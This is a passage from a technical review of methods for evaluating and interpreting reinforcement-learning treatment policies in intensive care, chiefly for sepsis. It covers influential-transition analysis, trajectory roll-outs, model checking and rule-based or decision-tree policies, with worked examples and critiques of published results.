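Matsson and Johansson measured how much prototypes affect the accuracy of policy evaluation in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate a policy's true value. Survival scored 1 and death −1. The estimates were wrong by 0.40 on average with an ordinary network as the model of behaviour, and by 0.46 with ten prototypes. The difference is equivalent to three percentage points of survival, which seems acceptable for a readable model. The error of 0.40, or 20 percentage points, is more worrying because it was there without any prototypes.

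### Single records that change the result

Sometimes an estimate depends heavily on one entry in the data. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, find such entries by removing them one at a time. The influence of entry *j* is the relative change in the estimated value:

$$\tilde{I}_j = \frac{\lvert \hat{v}_{-j} - \hat{v} \rvert}{\lvert \hat{v} \rvert}$$

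In the earlier example, three patients have weights of 8, 1 and 1, and the estimated survival rate is 80% because only the first survived. Removing the first patient lowers the estimate to zero, so that patient's influence is 100%. Removing either of the others raises it to 8/9, or about 89%, so each of them has an influence of about 11%.

Gottesman and colleagues mostly used a different estimator, fitted Q-evaluation. In their version, the Q-value of a treatment is an average over similar past cases in which patients received it. This let them remove a single *transition*, one step in one patient's stay, instead of a whole patient. They derived formulas for the influence of every transition, which avoided repeating the evaluation thousands of times.

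If no transition changes the estimate by more than 5%, they regard it as stable. If some do, a clinician examines them and decides whether they are typical. But if an influential transition leads to a state where no similar patient received the recommended treatment, the data can't support an evaluation, and no clinician needs to look. They tried these rules on a simulator of tumour growth, for a policy of 15 months of chemotherapy followed by 15 months without:

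| Simulated data | What the method flagged | Error in the estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Enough patients | Nothing | Under 1% |
| Too few patients | A sequence ending where no similar case had the recommended treatment | 38% |
| Somewhat random responses to treatment | Several transitions typical of the expected course | 8% |
| More random responses, with extreme outliers | Several transitions that depart sharply from the expected course | 23% |

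They also applied the method to real intensive-care patients with acute hypotension (dangerously low blood pressure). The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done in the 50 most similar cases. The method flagged six of 6,863 transitions, and an intensive-care doctor reviewed those six.

One transition had an influence of 29%. The record appeared to show the patient's blood pressure dropping sharply, to severe hypotension, and recovering without treatment. The doctor noticed that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable blood pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was an error or a harmless brief dip. When the team replaced it with the patient's last normal value, 80 mmHg, the transition lost its high influence. In another case, a patient deteriorated suddenly but seemed to receive fluid only at the next time step. The doctor attributed this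 to a wrong time stamp, and correcting it also removed the influence.

These faults are in the evidence rather than in the policy, and a clinician who saw only the recommendations would not have found them. One reading among thousands could change the result by more than a quarter.

The method is much less suited to finding errors that many records share. If an unrecorded factor such as swelling biased 2,000 transitions, removing any one of them would hardly change the estimate, so the method would flag none. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation can fail even when no transition is influential. They also found that the influential patients differed between three versions of importance sampling applied to the same data, so a team has to repeat the check for each estimator it uses.

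When people correct only the records that affect the result, a team that hopes for a high estimate might look harder for errors in records that lower it. A doctor could reduce this risk by reviewing the flagged transitions without knowing whether each one raises or lowers the estimate.

### Following the model's predictions for a patient

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, examined what the AI Clinician's own model predicts will happen if a patient receives the treatments it recommends. They rebuilt the policy from 20,090 admissions using the original team's code. Each prediction, or *roll-out*, starts in a patient's state, applies the recommended treatment and draws the next state at random according to the model's transition probabilities. This repeats until the model predicts survival or death, or 20 steps have passed. The researchers compared five roll-outs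 per patient with the patient's medical notes.

The team chose patients for whom the model seemed most likely to be wrong. In one group, the model's recommendations were much more aggressive than usual care, and clinicians had followed them at most 1% of the time. In the other, predicted outcomes were far better than real ones. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it cannot show how common they are, so the team followed up with counts over the whole dataset.

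The first patient they describe was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors had stopped or greatly reduced her fluids and vasopressors and were gently removing fluid from her body. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kg per minute, which could have caused fluid to collect in her lungs. Several roll-outs then predicted that she would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors. Her predicted blood pressure barely changed after the drug, although a vasopressor normally acts within half an hour.

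The training data contained 632 blocks from her state. Clinicians had given the recommended treatment in six of them, and all six patients survived. Of the patients who received the most common treatment, about 30 mL of fluid, 148 survived and 13 died, a survival rate of about 92%. The model therefore rated the recommended treatment higher. But if that treatment had the same 92% survival rate, there would still be about a 60% chance (0.92⁶) that all six patients survived.

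Other states showed similar disagreement. In the 100 states where clinicians had followed the policy's recommendation least often, they had given the recommended treatment an average of 6.4 times and the most common treatment an average of 154.5 times. In 99 of these states the most common treatment included no vasopressor, but in 87 the policy recommended one. The 100 states accounted for 26.2% of all transitions in the training data.

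The second patient had advanced lung cancer and pneumonia, and died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. All five roll-outs predicted survival. The model's state did not include the cancer, and no dose of fluid or vasopressor could have treated it. Some roll-outs ended after only four hours.

Ji and colleagues traced the early endings to how the original team had prepared the data. Records stopped after at most 20 steps, and the program then added a final transition to survival or death, even if the patient was still in intensive care. Because the model doesn't track elapsed time, it can't learn that many stays end at step 20, and it spreads those endings over earlier steps. As a simplified example, if stays last 14 steps on average and each step has the same chance of being the last, 1 in 14 stays ends after the first four hours and about 20%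 end within 12.

This explains how the AI Clinician's developers, who compared average lengths, could report a close match between simulated and real stays. Ji and colleagues compared the full distributions and found that the distribution of real lengths was roughly bell-shaped, while simulated stays were most often short, and longer ones were steadily rarer.

They also counted how often surviving patients left while receiving a vasopressor, which happened in 4.9% of such stays in the training data but 52.8% of the roll-outs under the learned policy. Some of the 4.9% may be an effect of the four-hour blocks, because a patient who stopped the drug early in the last block still counts as receiving it. Policy iteration then magnified this small flaw by favouring treatments whose value the model overestimates.

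Neither the table of recommendations nor a chart of feature scores would have shown that patients in the policy's roll-outs went straight from vasopressors to discharge. But the method needs a model that predicts the patient's next state, and many neural policies don't have one. A team would have to train one separately, and an implausible roll-out might come from errors in that model rather than from the policy.

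### What a doctor seems to be aiming for

*What-if explanations* describe a treatment policy by the outcomes it appears to value. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, applied them to doctors rather than to a learned policy. They illustrate the idea with a cancer treatment that shrinks a tumour but has side effects. The reward for a treatment is a weighted sum of its predicted results:

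$$R = w_{\text{tumour}} \times \text{tumour size} + w_{\text{effects}} \times \text{side effects}$$

Both weights are negative because both outcomes are bad. Suppose treatment would reduce a tumour's size from 10 to 6 and increase the side effects from 2 to 5. With weights of −0.7 on size and −0.3 on side effects, the reward is −5.7 with treatment and −7.6 without, so a doctor who looks one step ahead should treat. With the weights swapped, the rewards are −5.3 and −4.4, so the doctor should wait.

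In practice, the records show the doctors' decisions, but the weights are unknown. The method starts with random weights, finds the best policy under those weights and predicts its outcomes. It then adjusts the weights to bring these outcomes closer to those of the doctors' decisions, and repeats. A separate network predicts what would have happened under other treatments.

For 6,631 intensive-care patients who received antibiotics, lowering the temperature had the largest weight, followed by the white blood cell count. Both can indicate infection, so these weights agree with clinical guidelines. The resulting policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for the alternatives. Bica and colleagues reported no faults in the doctors' policy.

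This agreement doesn't show that doctors reason with these weights, and Bica and colleagues don't claim they do. In the tumour example, a decision to treat shows only that four points of tumour size matter more than three points of side effects, and many pairs of weights meet that condition. The method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and that the weights don't change during a patient's stay.

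Applying this to a learned policy might be more useful here. Developers already know the reward they chose, but they may not know which short-term effects the policy prioritizes as a result. For example, if a vasopressin policy turned out to put a large weight on reducing noradrenaline, a clinician could ask whether that goal had displaced survival.

### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

Five roll-outs are a small sample of what might happen to a patient. When a model has a limited number of states, software can calculate the exact probability of an outcome over all possible courses. Gross does this for ICU-Sepsis, the public benchmark built from about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. The benchmark has 716 clinical states and the usual 25 treatments, and its data were prepared as in the AI Clinician.

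In a Markov decision process, the next state depends on the current state and on a choice of treatment. A fixed policy removes the choice:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = P\big(s' \mid s, \pi(s)\big)$$

This leaves a *Markov chain*, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. Gross's software, COOL-MC, builds the chain starting from the mix of patients at admission. For each state it reaches, it gives the network that cluster's 47 average measurements, records the recommended treatment and keeps only the transitions for that treatment. For the network Gross trained, this reduced the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045.

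A *model checker*, in this case a program named Storm, then answers questions about the chain. Suppose a policy's chain has two clinical states. An unstable patient becomes stable with probability 0.5, remains unstable with probability 0.3 and dies with probability 0.2. A stable patient survives with probability 0.9 and becomes unstable again with probability 0.1. If *u* and *v* are the chances of eventual survival from the unstable and stable states:

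$$u = 0.5v + 0.3u, \qquad v = 0.9 + 0.1u$$

Solving the two equations gives *u* ≈ 0.69 and *v* ≈ 0.97. ICU-Sepsis needs an equation for every clinical state, but the principle is the same. Storm can also search over all policies for the highest and lowest possible probability. Gross reports these results, among others:

| Question | Policy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patient survive? | Best possible | 0.8751 |
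| Does the patient survive? | Worst possible | 0.633 |
| Does the patient survive? | Trained network | 0.8751 |
| Does the patient survive without ever receiving either treatment? | Trained network | 0.2159 |
| Does the patient ever receive the maximum fluid dose without a vasopressor? | Trained network | 0.5414 |
| Does the patient ever receive the maximum dose of both? | Trained network | 0.1029 |

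A clinician can read the bottom three rows without knowing anything about neural networks, and might well object to giving more than half of all patients the maximum dose of fluid. Clinicians can also ask more specific questions, such as how often the policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure.

Some answers are easy to misread. Gross reports that, under any policy, at least 52.74% of patients pass through a state with low blood pressure, and calls this unavoidable, but the figure includes patients who already have low blood pressure at admission. He also finds that at least 5.04% of patients die without first having a high SOFA score. The policy that achieves this minimum may not be good, because it could let more patients develop organ failure before they die.

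### Equal survival, different reasons

The trained network achieved the best possible survival rate, so an evaluation based on outcome alone would rate it as optimal. Gross then examined the network's inputs in two ways. *Feature pruning* removes an input's effect by setting to zero all the weights that connect it to the network's first layer. COOL-MC rebuilds the Markov chain for the altered network, and the fall in survival measures how much the policy depended on that input. *Permutation importance*, in Gross's version, measures for each state how much shuffling an input's values changes the choice of treatment.

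The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input by both measures. Pruning it caused the largest fall in survival, and it ranked first for permutation importance in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the network continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and so might fail on patients outside the model.

A perfect score can't rule this out, because survival in the model depends only on which treatment the policy recommends in each state. Suppose one network bases its choices on blood pressure and another on the previous dose of fluid, and both recommend the same treatment in all 716 states. Their Markov chains are identical, so Storm computes the same result for every query about outcomes. The networks can still recommend different treatments for a real patient. For example, a patient at a hospital that gives little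 fluid might have very low blood pressure and a small previous dose, a combination unlike any cluster average.

It is less certain whether Gross's network has this fault. His single-author preprint reports a result for one network, which was trained in an unusual way. Storm first computed an optimal treatment for each state, and the network learned to copy these treatments. During further training, a safety mechanism called a shield replaced any suboptimal choice with an optimal one. The survival rate of 0.8751 therefore shows that the network copied the solution successfully, not that reinforcement learning found it. A network can copy a table of 716 treatments using any inputs that distinguish the states, whether or not those inputs make clinical sense.

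The inputs are also cluster averages. In ICU-Sepsis, the "previous dose" is the average dose that clinicians gave to patients in that cluster. This may differ from the dose the policy just recommended, so it is hard to say that the network continues its own last dose. Pruning and shuffling create combinations of measurements that never occurred in training, such as a severely ill patient whose previous dose is zero, and a network's response to them may be arbitrary.

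The 93.4% figure is how often an input ranks first, so an input could rank first everywhere while having only slightly more effect than the next one. The ranking can also depend on the units. If a network receives fluid in millilitres and lactate in mmol per litre, without a common scale, shuffling the fluid values changes the inputs by much larger amounts than shuffling the lactate values.

Attention to past doses is not always a fault. A doctor needs to know how much fluid a patient has already had, and the sepsis networks that Lu and colleagues trained without past doses recommended a vasopressor at every time point. Training several networks on the same optimal treatments without the fluid input would directly test whether that input is needed. If they also reached 0.8751, it would be unnecessary and developers could remove it. Gross suggests retraining the network to rely on it less.

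### What an exact answer covers

Storm computes exact probabilities for the model it receives, but that model's transition probabilities are estimated from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, some from few cases. The best possible policy benefits most from estimates that happen to be too high, so 0.8751 is probably optimistic. Gross says his results should not guide clinical practice, as do the benchmark's developers. A query could supply evidence for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, but only alongside separate evidence that the model resembles real patients.

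COOL-MC also requires a policy that chooses from a fixed list of treatments using only the current state. This excludes recurrent networks unless developers add the relevant history to the state. Very large models can exceed the computer's memory, even after applying the policy reduces them to a chain.

Formal queries and roll-outs could still be useful together. ICU-Sepsis follows the same data preparation in which Ji and colleagues found implausible discharges, and may share the flaw. A team could use Storm to calculate how often patients go directly to survival from a state in which the network recommends a vasopressor. If the result were close to the 52.8% that Ji and colleagues found, a doctor would have good reason to doubt the survival rate of 0.8751.

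## Can a policy be readable from the start, and what does that cost?

Post-hoc explanations, roll-outs and formal queries all examine a policy that nobody can read directly. A team can instead learn a policy in a form that people can follow, such as a decision tree or a rule list. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the reader goes down it until one applies. An invented list for sepsis could be:

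1. If mean blood pressure is below 65 mmHg and lactate is above 2 mmol/L, give fluid and a vasopressor.
2. Otherwise, if mean blood pressure is below 65 mmHg, give fluid.
3. Otherwise, give neither.

When a policy is written as a list of rules, a doctor can object to a rule without knowing anything about the algorithm that found it. The list is the policy itself, not an approximation of it like a surrogate tree. The important questions are where the rules come from and whether patients would do worse under them than under a more complex policy.

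### Learning the rules from clinicians' decisions

Matsson and colleagues, who had objected to the opacity of an early sepsis network, trained decision trees to predict what clinicians would do and then turned the trees into a policy. This is a form of behaviour cloning. They tested the method on sepsis and on rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic disease in which the immune system inflames the joints. Arthritis patients see their doctor roughly every six months, and the doctor chooses among eight options, ranging from no drug to combinations of older and newer drugs.

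A single tree for arthritis was needlessly complicated. Patients usually stay on the same treatment, so the tree split them by previous treatment first and then repeated many of the same rules in each branch. The team therefore used separate trees. One predicts whether the patient changes treatment, and another, trained only on visits where treatment changed, predicts the new treatment. A third handles the first treatment decision, which follows guidelines more closely than later ones.

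For decisions after the first, the two trees combine as follows:

$$p(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} 1 - c(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is the current treatment} \\ c(s)\, q(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the probability of a change, and *q* is the second tree's probability for treatment *a* after removing the current treatment and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the first tree gives a 0.5 probability of a change, and the second gives 0.48 for treatment A, 0.32 for B and 0.2 for the current treatment. After removing the current treatment and rescaling, A has 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and B has 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. The final probabilities are 0.5 for staying on the current treatment, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for B.

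Readers can compare the resulting trees with what they know of arthritis care. Patients often changed treatment after a period without drugs or on an older drug alone, especially if their disease was active. For a large group of other patients, the probability of changing treatment was below 7%.

### Keeping to the most common treatments

To get a policy, Matsson and colleagues keep only the *k* most common treatments for each kind of patient and rescale their probabilities:

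$$\pi(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(a \mid s)}{Z_k(s)} & \text{if } a \text{ is among the } k \text{ most common treatments} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Z* is the total probability of the treatments that remain. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and *k* = 2, *Z* is 0.8, so the policy drops the third treatment and gives the first a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the second 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. With *k* = 1 the policy always recommends the first treatment, and with *k* = 3 it is identical to the model of the clinicians. When the policy leaves more than one option, the doctor chooses, using the probabilities as a guide.

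A variant also uses outcomes. Among the *k* most common treatments, it recommends the one with the best average outcome for patients in the same leaf (an end point of the tree).

The team compared these policies with four from reinforcement learning, using 1,565 arthritis patients and 11,482 sepsis patients. One was Q-learning on clustered states, as in the AI Clinician, and another was a deep Q-network (DQN). The other two use networks designed for fixed records. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only treatments that clinicians were likely to give, and conservative Q-learning (CQL) penalises high Q-values for treatments missing from the data. The figures are averages over 50 random splits of the patients:

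| Policy | Arthritis, value | Arthritis, effective sample size | Sepsis, value | Sepsis, effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 | 779.0 | 71.6 | 2,297.0 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406.1 | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Two most common | 0.0 | 566.1 | 74.6 | 277.7 |
| Three most common | −0.5 | 639.2 | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17.1 | 85.3 | 6.9 |
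| Q-learning on clusters | 0.0 | 3.0 | 86.0 | 14.0 |
| DQN | 0.0 | 5.3 | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| BCQ | −1.8 | 7.3 | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| CQL | −0.9 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

In arthritis, the value is 10 minus the disease activity score at the next visit, and a score of 10 separates low from moderate disease. The clinicians' value of −1.1 means an average activity score of 11.1, compared with an estimated 9.3 for always giving the most common treatment. In sepsis, survival scores 100 and death −100, so a value of 71.6 corresponds to 85.8% survival and 74.1 to about 87%.

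The high sepsis scores mean little. In the last row, a policy that picks treatments at random has the highest estimated value, equivalent to 99% survival, because the estimate depends on fewer than two patients' worth of data. The neural policies' scores of 83 to 89 have nearly the same problem.

The results for the most common treatments have much better support, but they are more convincing for arthritis than for sepsis. In arthritis, the middle half of the 50 estimates for the single most common treatment runs from 0.4 to 0.8, well above the clinicians' range of −1.2 to −1.0. In sepsis, it runs from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the clinicians' value. The splits reuse the same patients, so these ranges understate how much the results could differ in new patients.

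The estimates may also be biased. When *k* is 1, the arthritis policy recommends a change only if the first tree predicts a more than 50% chance of one, so it often keeps patients on their current drug. Patients tend to stay on drugs that suit them. The state includes disease activity, which accounts for part of this, but doctors may know that a drug is working from signs missing in the registry. When the team instead raised the probability of a change by up to 50 percentage points, the estimates varied much more, but estimated disease activity also fell for most values of *k*, so the data oddly seem to favour both fewer changes and more.

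The sepsis estimates could be too high for a similar reason. A patient who received an uncommon treatment at any step gets a weight of zero. If doctors gave uncommon treatments to patients who were unusually ill in ways the state omits, the remaining patients would survive more often regardless of the policy.

### Why these policies are easier to evaluate

Matsson gives an example of the alternative in his thesis. He built an arthritis policy with clustered states and Q-learning, following the AI Clinician's approach. He evaluated it on an average of 779 patients, but the effective sample size was only 3. Softening the policy to give every treatment at least a 1% chance raised the effective sample size only to 5.

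Part of the difficulty is that arthritis treatment varies widely between patients. Matsson found that among 6,015 patients who started one of the newer drugs, the number of distinct treatment sequences approached the number of patients as the sequences grew longer. A policy that prescribes one particular sequence will therefore match the treatment of very few patients, unless that sequence is common.

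The top-*k* policies stay close to common paths by design, which also limits the importance weights. In the example with *k* = 2, the policy's probability divided by the clinicians' is 0.625/0.5 = 1.25 for the first treatment and 0.375/0.3 = 1.25 for the second. Every permitted treatment has the same ratio, 1/*Z*. Suppose that 2,297 sepsis patients each have six decisions with these probabilities. About 26% of the patients (0.8⁶) receive a permitted treatment every time, and they all have equal weight, so the effective sample size is about 602. With *k* = 1, only 1.6% (0.5⁶) match throughout, or about 36 patients. The real effective sample sizes, 278 and 64, differ from these because some treatment decisions are more predictable than others.

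Trees make the policy both readable and easier to evaluate. A tree fitted to clinicians' decisions groups patients who received similar treatment, so each leaf has a short description and a common treatment supported by many records. In these experiments, every leaf had to contain at least 1% of the training decisions.

But a readable policy can't always be evaluated reliably from the records. The zero-drug policy takes one sentence to write down, yet its estimated value was misleading. A neural policy that kept to the three most common treatments could be easy to evaluate and still be opaque.

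### Better treatments that few doctors use

A policy that stays close to practice can't recommend a better treatment that few clinicians use, and it repeats clinicians' shared mistakes. If most doctors give too much fluid to a certain kind of patient, a policy with *k* = 1 recommends too much fluid for all of them.

Limiting a policy to the *k* most common treatments in each leaf can matter more when the leaf is large. Suppose a leaf covers 100 patients, and five of them received an uncommon treatment and survived, while 80% of the others survived. Ignoring that treatment loses little, because all five would survive about a third of the time (0.8⁵) even if it were no better. In a leaf with 10,000 patients, 500 might have received the uncommon treatment, with 90% surviving compared with 80% of the others. Chance would be very unlikely to explain that difference, although confounding still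 could. A policy with *k* = 3 would ignore the treatment in both leaves if three others were more common.

A minimum count, like the AI Clinician's filter for rare transitions, would treat the two leaves differently. The outcome-based variant is less cautious in another way, since it can recommend the third most common treatment over the most common one. In sepsis, its estimated value rose to 85.3, but the effective sample size fell to 6.9. Matsson and colleagues add that unrecorded differences between patients in the same leaf could bias that value upwards.

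### Recommendations only where doctors disagree

A policy can also be shorter if it makes no recommendation most of the time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, made recommendations only in situations where doctors had treated similar patients differently. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays with low blood pressure from MIMIC-III, divided into hours. The options were no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor or both, and did not include doses.

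The first step is to define similarity. The team chose 20 variables that best predicted treatment, added others that clinicians considered important, and learned a weight for each:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\sum_j w_j^2 (x_j - x'_j)^2\right)$$

Two patients count as neighbours if their similarity is at least 0.95. A treatment is permissible if at least 20 neighbours received it, and a moment with more than one permissible treatment is a *decision point*. For example, if 35 neighbours received no treatment, 22 received a vasopressor and three received fluid, the policy has to choose between no treatment and a vasopressor.

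The team then grouped the decision points into regions. They split a region if patients who received different treatments had clearly different measurements, or if patients often left it and re-entered within three hours. This reduced 102,844 hourly records with mean blood pressure below 65 mmHg to 19 regions. At all other times, the model follows usual practice.

With so few decisions, each importance weight includes fewer ratios. A policy that agrees with doctors 90% of the time would agree on all 72 hourly decisions for only about one patient in 2,000 (0.9⁷²). A policy that makes three decisions and agrees half the time would agree on all of them for one patient in eight. The three policies that Zhang and colleagues learned had effective sample sizes between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Their estimated values were higher than that of current practice (−0.30 to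 −0.48, against −0.67), though these scores do not translate directly into survival.

The three policies came from three different rewards: survival, a low estimated risk of death, and higher blood pressure. Because each policy has only 19 entries, the team could put all three side by side with the clinicians' choices and go through them:

- Patients in region 2 had slightly low blood pressure but otherwise reassuring measurements. Clinicians tended to give a vasopressor, while two of the three policies recommended nothing. The team thought that the more cautious advice might be reasonable.
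- Patients in region 6 had already received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen. The policies tended to recommend more fluid with a vasopressor, although doctors may have held back to protect the lungs.
- Regions 17 and 18 contained the most severe cases, and two policies recommended no treatment.

The last of these resembles the undertreatment of the sickest patients that several groups found in neural policies, but here a reader can find it by looking at two entries. The team suggests that treatment made little difference to such patients and calls for more discussion of them.

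A policy with few regions can still have regions that are hard to interpret. In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported that in an earlier version with 33 regions, the smallest contained 13 decision points and the largest 117,730. A description of the average patient can hide a great deal of variety in a region that large. In the later version, patients in the same region who received different treatments could still differ by up to one standard deviation, on average, in any variable. If those who got a vasopressor had blood pressure almost one standard deviation lower, the doctors may have been responding to that difference rather than disagreeing about treatment.

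This is a deeper problem for the method, because doctors may treat patients who look similar in the data differently, for reasons the data omit. The team read the clinical notes of 50 patients whose treatment differed from the recommendation and found general plans, such as reducing vasopressors "as tolerated", but no reasons for specific choices. They accept that some regions may be confounded and present the recommendations as topics for investigation. Once experts have checked the recommendations and further trials have tested them, they could become written guidelines that doctors can use at the bedside without a computer.

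### Grouping patients by how they respond

Rules are readable only if the patient groups they use mean something to a clinician. In *Interpretable, Data-Driven Patient Grouping for Sepsis Treatment Decision Support*, Lin, Pachamanova and colleagues tried Minimal Representation Learning as an alternative to the AI Clinician's k-means clustering. The method starts with patients who have similar SOFA scores and splits them until the members of each group respond similarly to treatment.

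The comparison of the two methods used about 11,000 intensive-care records from the Boston area, with hourly data and decisions such as starting or stopping fluids, antibiotics or dialysis. The error in predicting a patient's next state was 0.446 with k-means and 0.346 with the new groups, which is 22% lower. This supports the idea that the new groups capture differences in how patients change over time.

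The comparison is weaker evidence that the groups are readable, because it measured prediction, not whether doctors could recognise the patients in each group. Still, a SOFA score is a more familiar starting point than a list of 48 averages. The team also simulated 1,097 patients and found fewer deaths and shorter stays under the new policy, but this simulation may be too optimistic, like the AI Clinician's roll-outs.

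### How much history a readable policy needs

A tree that uses only current measurements is easy to read, but it ignores what has already happened to the patient. In Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, the team tested how much history a model needs to predict clinicians' decisions. They used AUROC, a measure of how well the predicted probabilities separate cases in which clinicians gave a treatment from cases in which they did not. A score of 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect. Results for 4,391 arthritis patients and 20,932 sepsis patients included these:

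| Model | Information about the patient | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Current measurements | 58.8% | 78.2% |
| Decision tree | Previous treatment only | 94.7% | 90.6% |
| Decision tree | Current measurements and previous treatment | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| Decision tree | The same, plus two earlier steps and running totals | 96.4% | 92.6% |
| Ordinary neural network | The same as in the row above | 96.7% | 95.5% |
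| Recurrent neural network | Full history | 96.8% | 95.7% |
| Recurrent decision tree | Full history | 90.0% | 77.0% |

For arthritis, a tree with a simple summary of the past does almost as well as a network with the full history. For sepsis, the tree does about three points worse. Nearly all of that loss comes from using a tree rather than from summarizing the history, since an ordinary network with the same summary scores 95.5%, only 0.2 points below the recurrent network with the full history.

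The recurrent decision tree, the type of model used in POETREE, passes a learned summary of the history from one decision to the next. It did worse than a simple tree given only the previous treatment, and it needs further processing before people can interpret it, so its extra complexity brought no benefit in this comparison. The best interpretable model for sepsis was a prototype network, at 94.9%, though its encoder is harder to follow than a tree.

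Previous treatment predicts so well because doctors often repeat it, particularly later in a stay. This repetition makes the average score misleading. Matsson and colleagues divided sepsis patients by how quickly an early-warning score based on vital signs was changing. A simple statistical model given only the previous treatment scored about 7% lower than the prototype network for the two relatively stable groups, but 9% to 11% lower for the two groups whose condition was changing fastest. Adding current measurements and a little history reduced the gap to 2% or 3% in all four groups.

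Small errors in such a model also compound when researchers use it to evaluate a new policy. If the model's probability for the recorded treatment is 5% too low at each of 13 steps, the patient's importance weight is almost twice as large as it should be (1/0.95¹³ ≈ 1.95).

A more accurate tree can also be harder to read. A tree needed about 30 leaves to predict changes in arthritis treatment nearly as well as possible. The team thought people might struggle to understand a tree that size as a whole but could still follow the short path to one patient's recommendation. The team did not test this with clinicians.

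### Adding rules to a neural policy

Another approach keeps the network and adds if-then rules to it. The sepsis policy in *Delphi* (Tao, Qin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) combines a network's Q-values with rules, some from clinical guidelines and the others from a deep Q-network trained beforehand. Those from the Q-network may inherit its errors.

A rule in Delphi applies by degrees. One example recommends a medium dose of vasopressor if blood pressure is low and lactate is high. Each condition has a score between 0 and 1, and the rule's support is the product of these scores and a learned confidence weight:

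$$S = \omega \times \sigma\left(\frac{65 - \text{blood pressure}}{5}\right) \times \sigma\left(\frac{\text{lactate} - 2.5}{2}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

For a patient with a blood pressure of 55 and a lactate of 3.8, the two scores are σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and σ(0.65) ≈ 0.66. With a weight of 0.8, the support is 0.88 × 0.66 × 0.8, or about 0.46. The paper gives 0.504 because it rounds the scores to 0.9 and 0.7 before multiplying.

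The rounding is harmless, but "low" and "high" are matters of degree in this formula. At a blood pressure of exactly 65 the first score is 0.5, and at 75 it is still 0.12. The rule therefore gives some support to a vasopressor even when a doctor would say its conditions are not met. Training adjusts the weights between 0 and 1, so it could also leave a guideline rule with very little influence.

A gate then combines the rules' support with the network's Q-values to select the treatment. A reader can follow each rule but not the whole calculation, since the network may have decided the outcome. Finally, a language model writes an explanation. Unlike the rationale writers in the other sepsis systems, it has access to the evidence behind the choice, namely the Q-values and the rules that applied.

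Tao and colleagues report that removing the rules lowered the policy's estimated value from 1.47 to 0.91. But when they averaged the estimate over 100 random resamples of the patients, the version without rules scored slightly higher, at 0.80 against 0.78. The complete policy's drop from 1.47 to 0.78 under resampling suggests that a few patients had a large effect on the original estimate. It is therefore unclear whether the rules improve the policy.

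The team also asked eight intensive-care physicians to rate treatment decisions for 50 real patients, without telling them whether a decision came from Delphi or from the doctors who had treated the patient. Ratings were on a seven-point scale:

| Measure | Delphi | Treating doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Would adopt the decision | 83.75% | 78.00% |
| Understandability | 5.40 | 4.96 |
| Trust | 5.20 | 4.78 |
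| Safety | 5.01 | 4.54 |
| Time spent reviewing | 12.1 seconds | 4.18 seconds |

These differences are modest, and the paper gives no margins of error. Delphi's decisions also came with written explanations, which hospital records rarely contain. The text could have revealed which decisions were Delphi's, and raters may have preferred the explanation rather than the treatment. Attaching similar explanations to the treating doctors' decisions would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the treatment. The team interprets the longer reviewing time as a sign of reflection, but the physicians may have had more to read.

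In another blinded comparison, physicians preferred Delphi with explanations to a reinforcement-learning policy without them, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on each scale. Again, the two differed both in their treatments and in whether they came with explanations. When physicians rejected Delphi's advice, the most common reasons were that it left out key factors (30%), that it seemed too simple (25%), and that the explanation was unclear (20%). None of these ratings measures whether patients would have done better.

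### Does a readable policy perform worse?

Rudin and colleagues argue that when data consist of meaningful variables, such as laboratory results, a carefully built readable model can often predict about as well as a black box, although many researchers assume that a simpler model must perform worse.

The evidence on predicting clinicians' decisions mostly supports readable policies. In the behaviour-cloning experiments, a set of three decision trees for arthritis reached an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 91.8% for a recurrent network. The trees benefited from the team's knowledge that patients usually stay on one treatment. Sepsis care doesn't divide as neatly into deciding whether to change treatment and choosing the new one, and there the trees scored 86.8% against the network's 88.1%. Matsson and colleagues accept that simple models may sometimes fit the data poorly.

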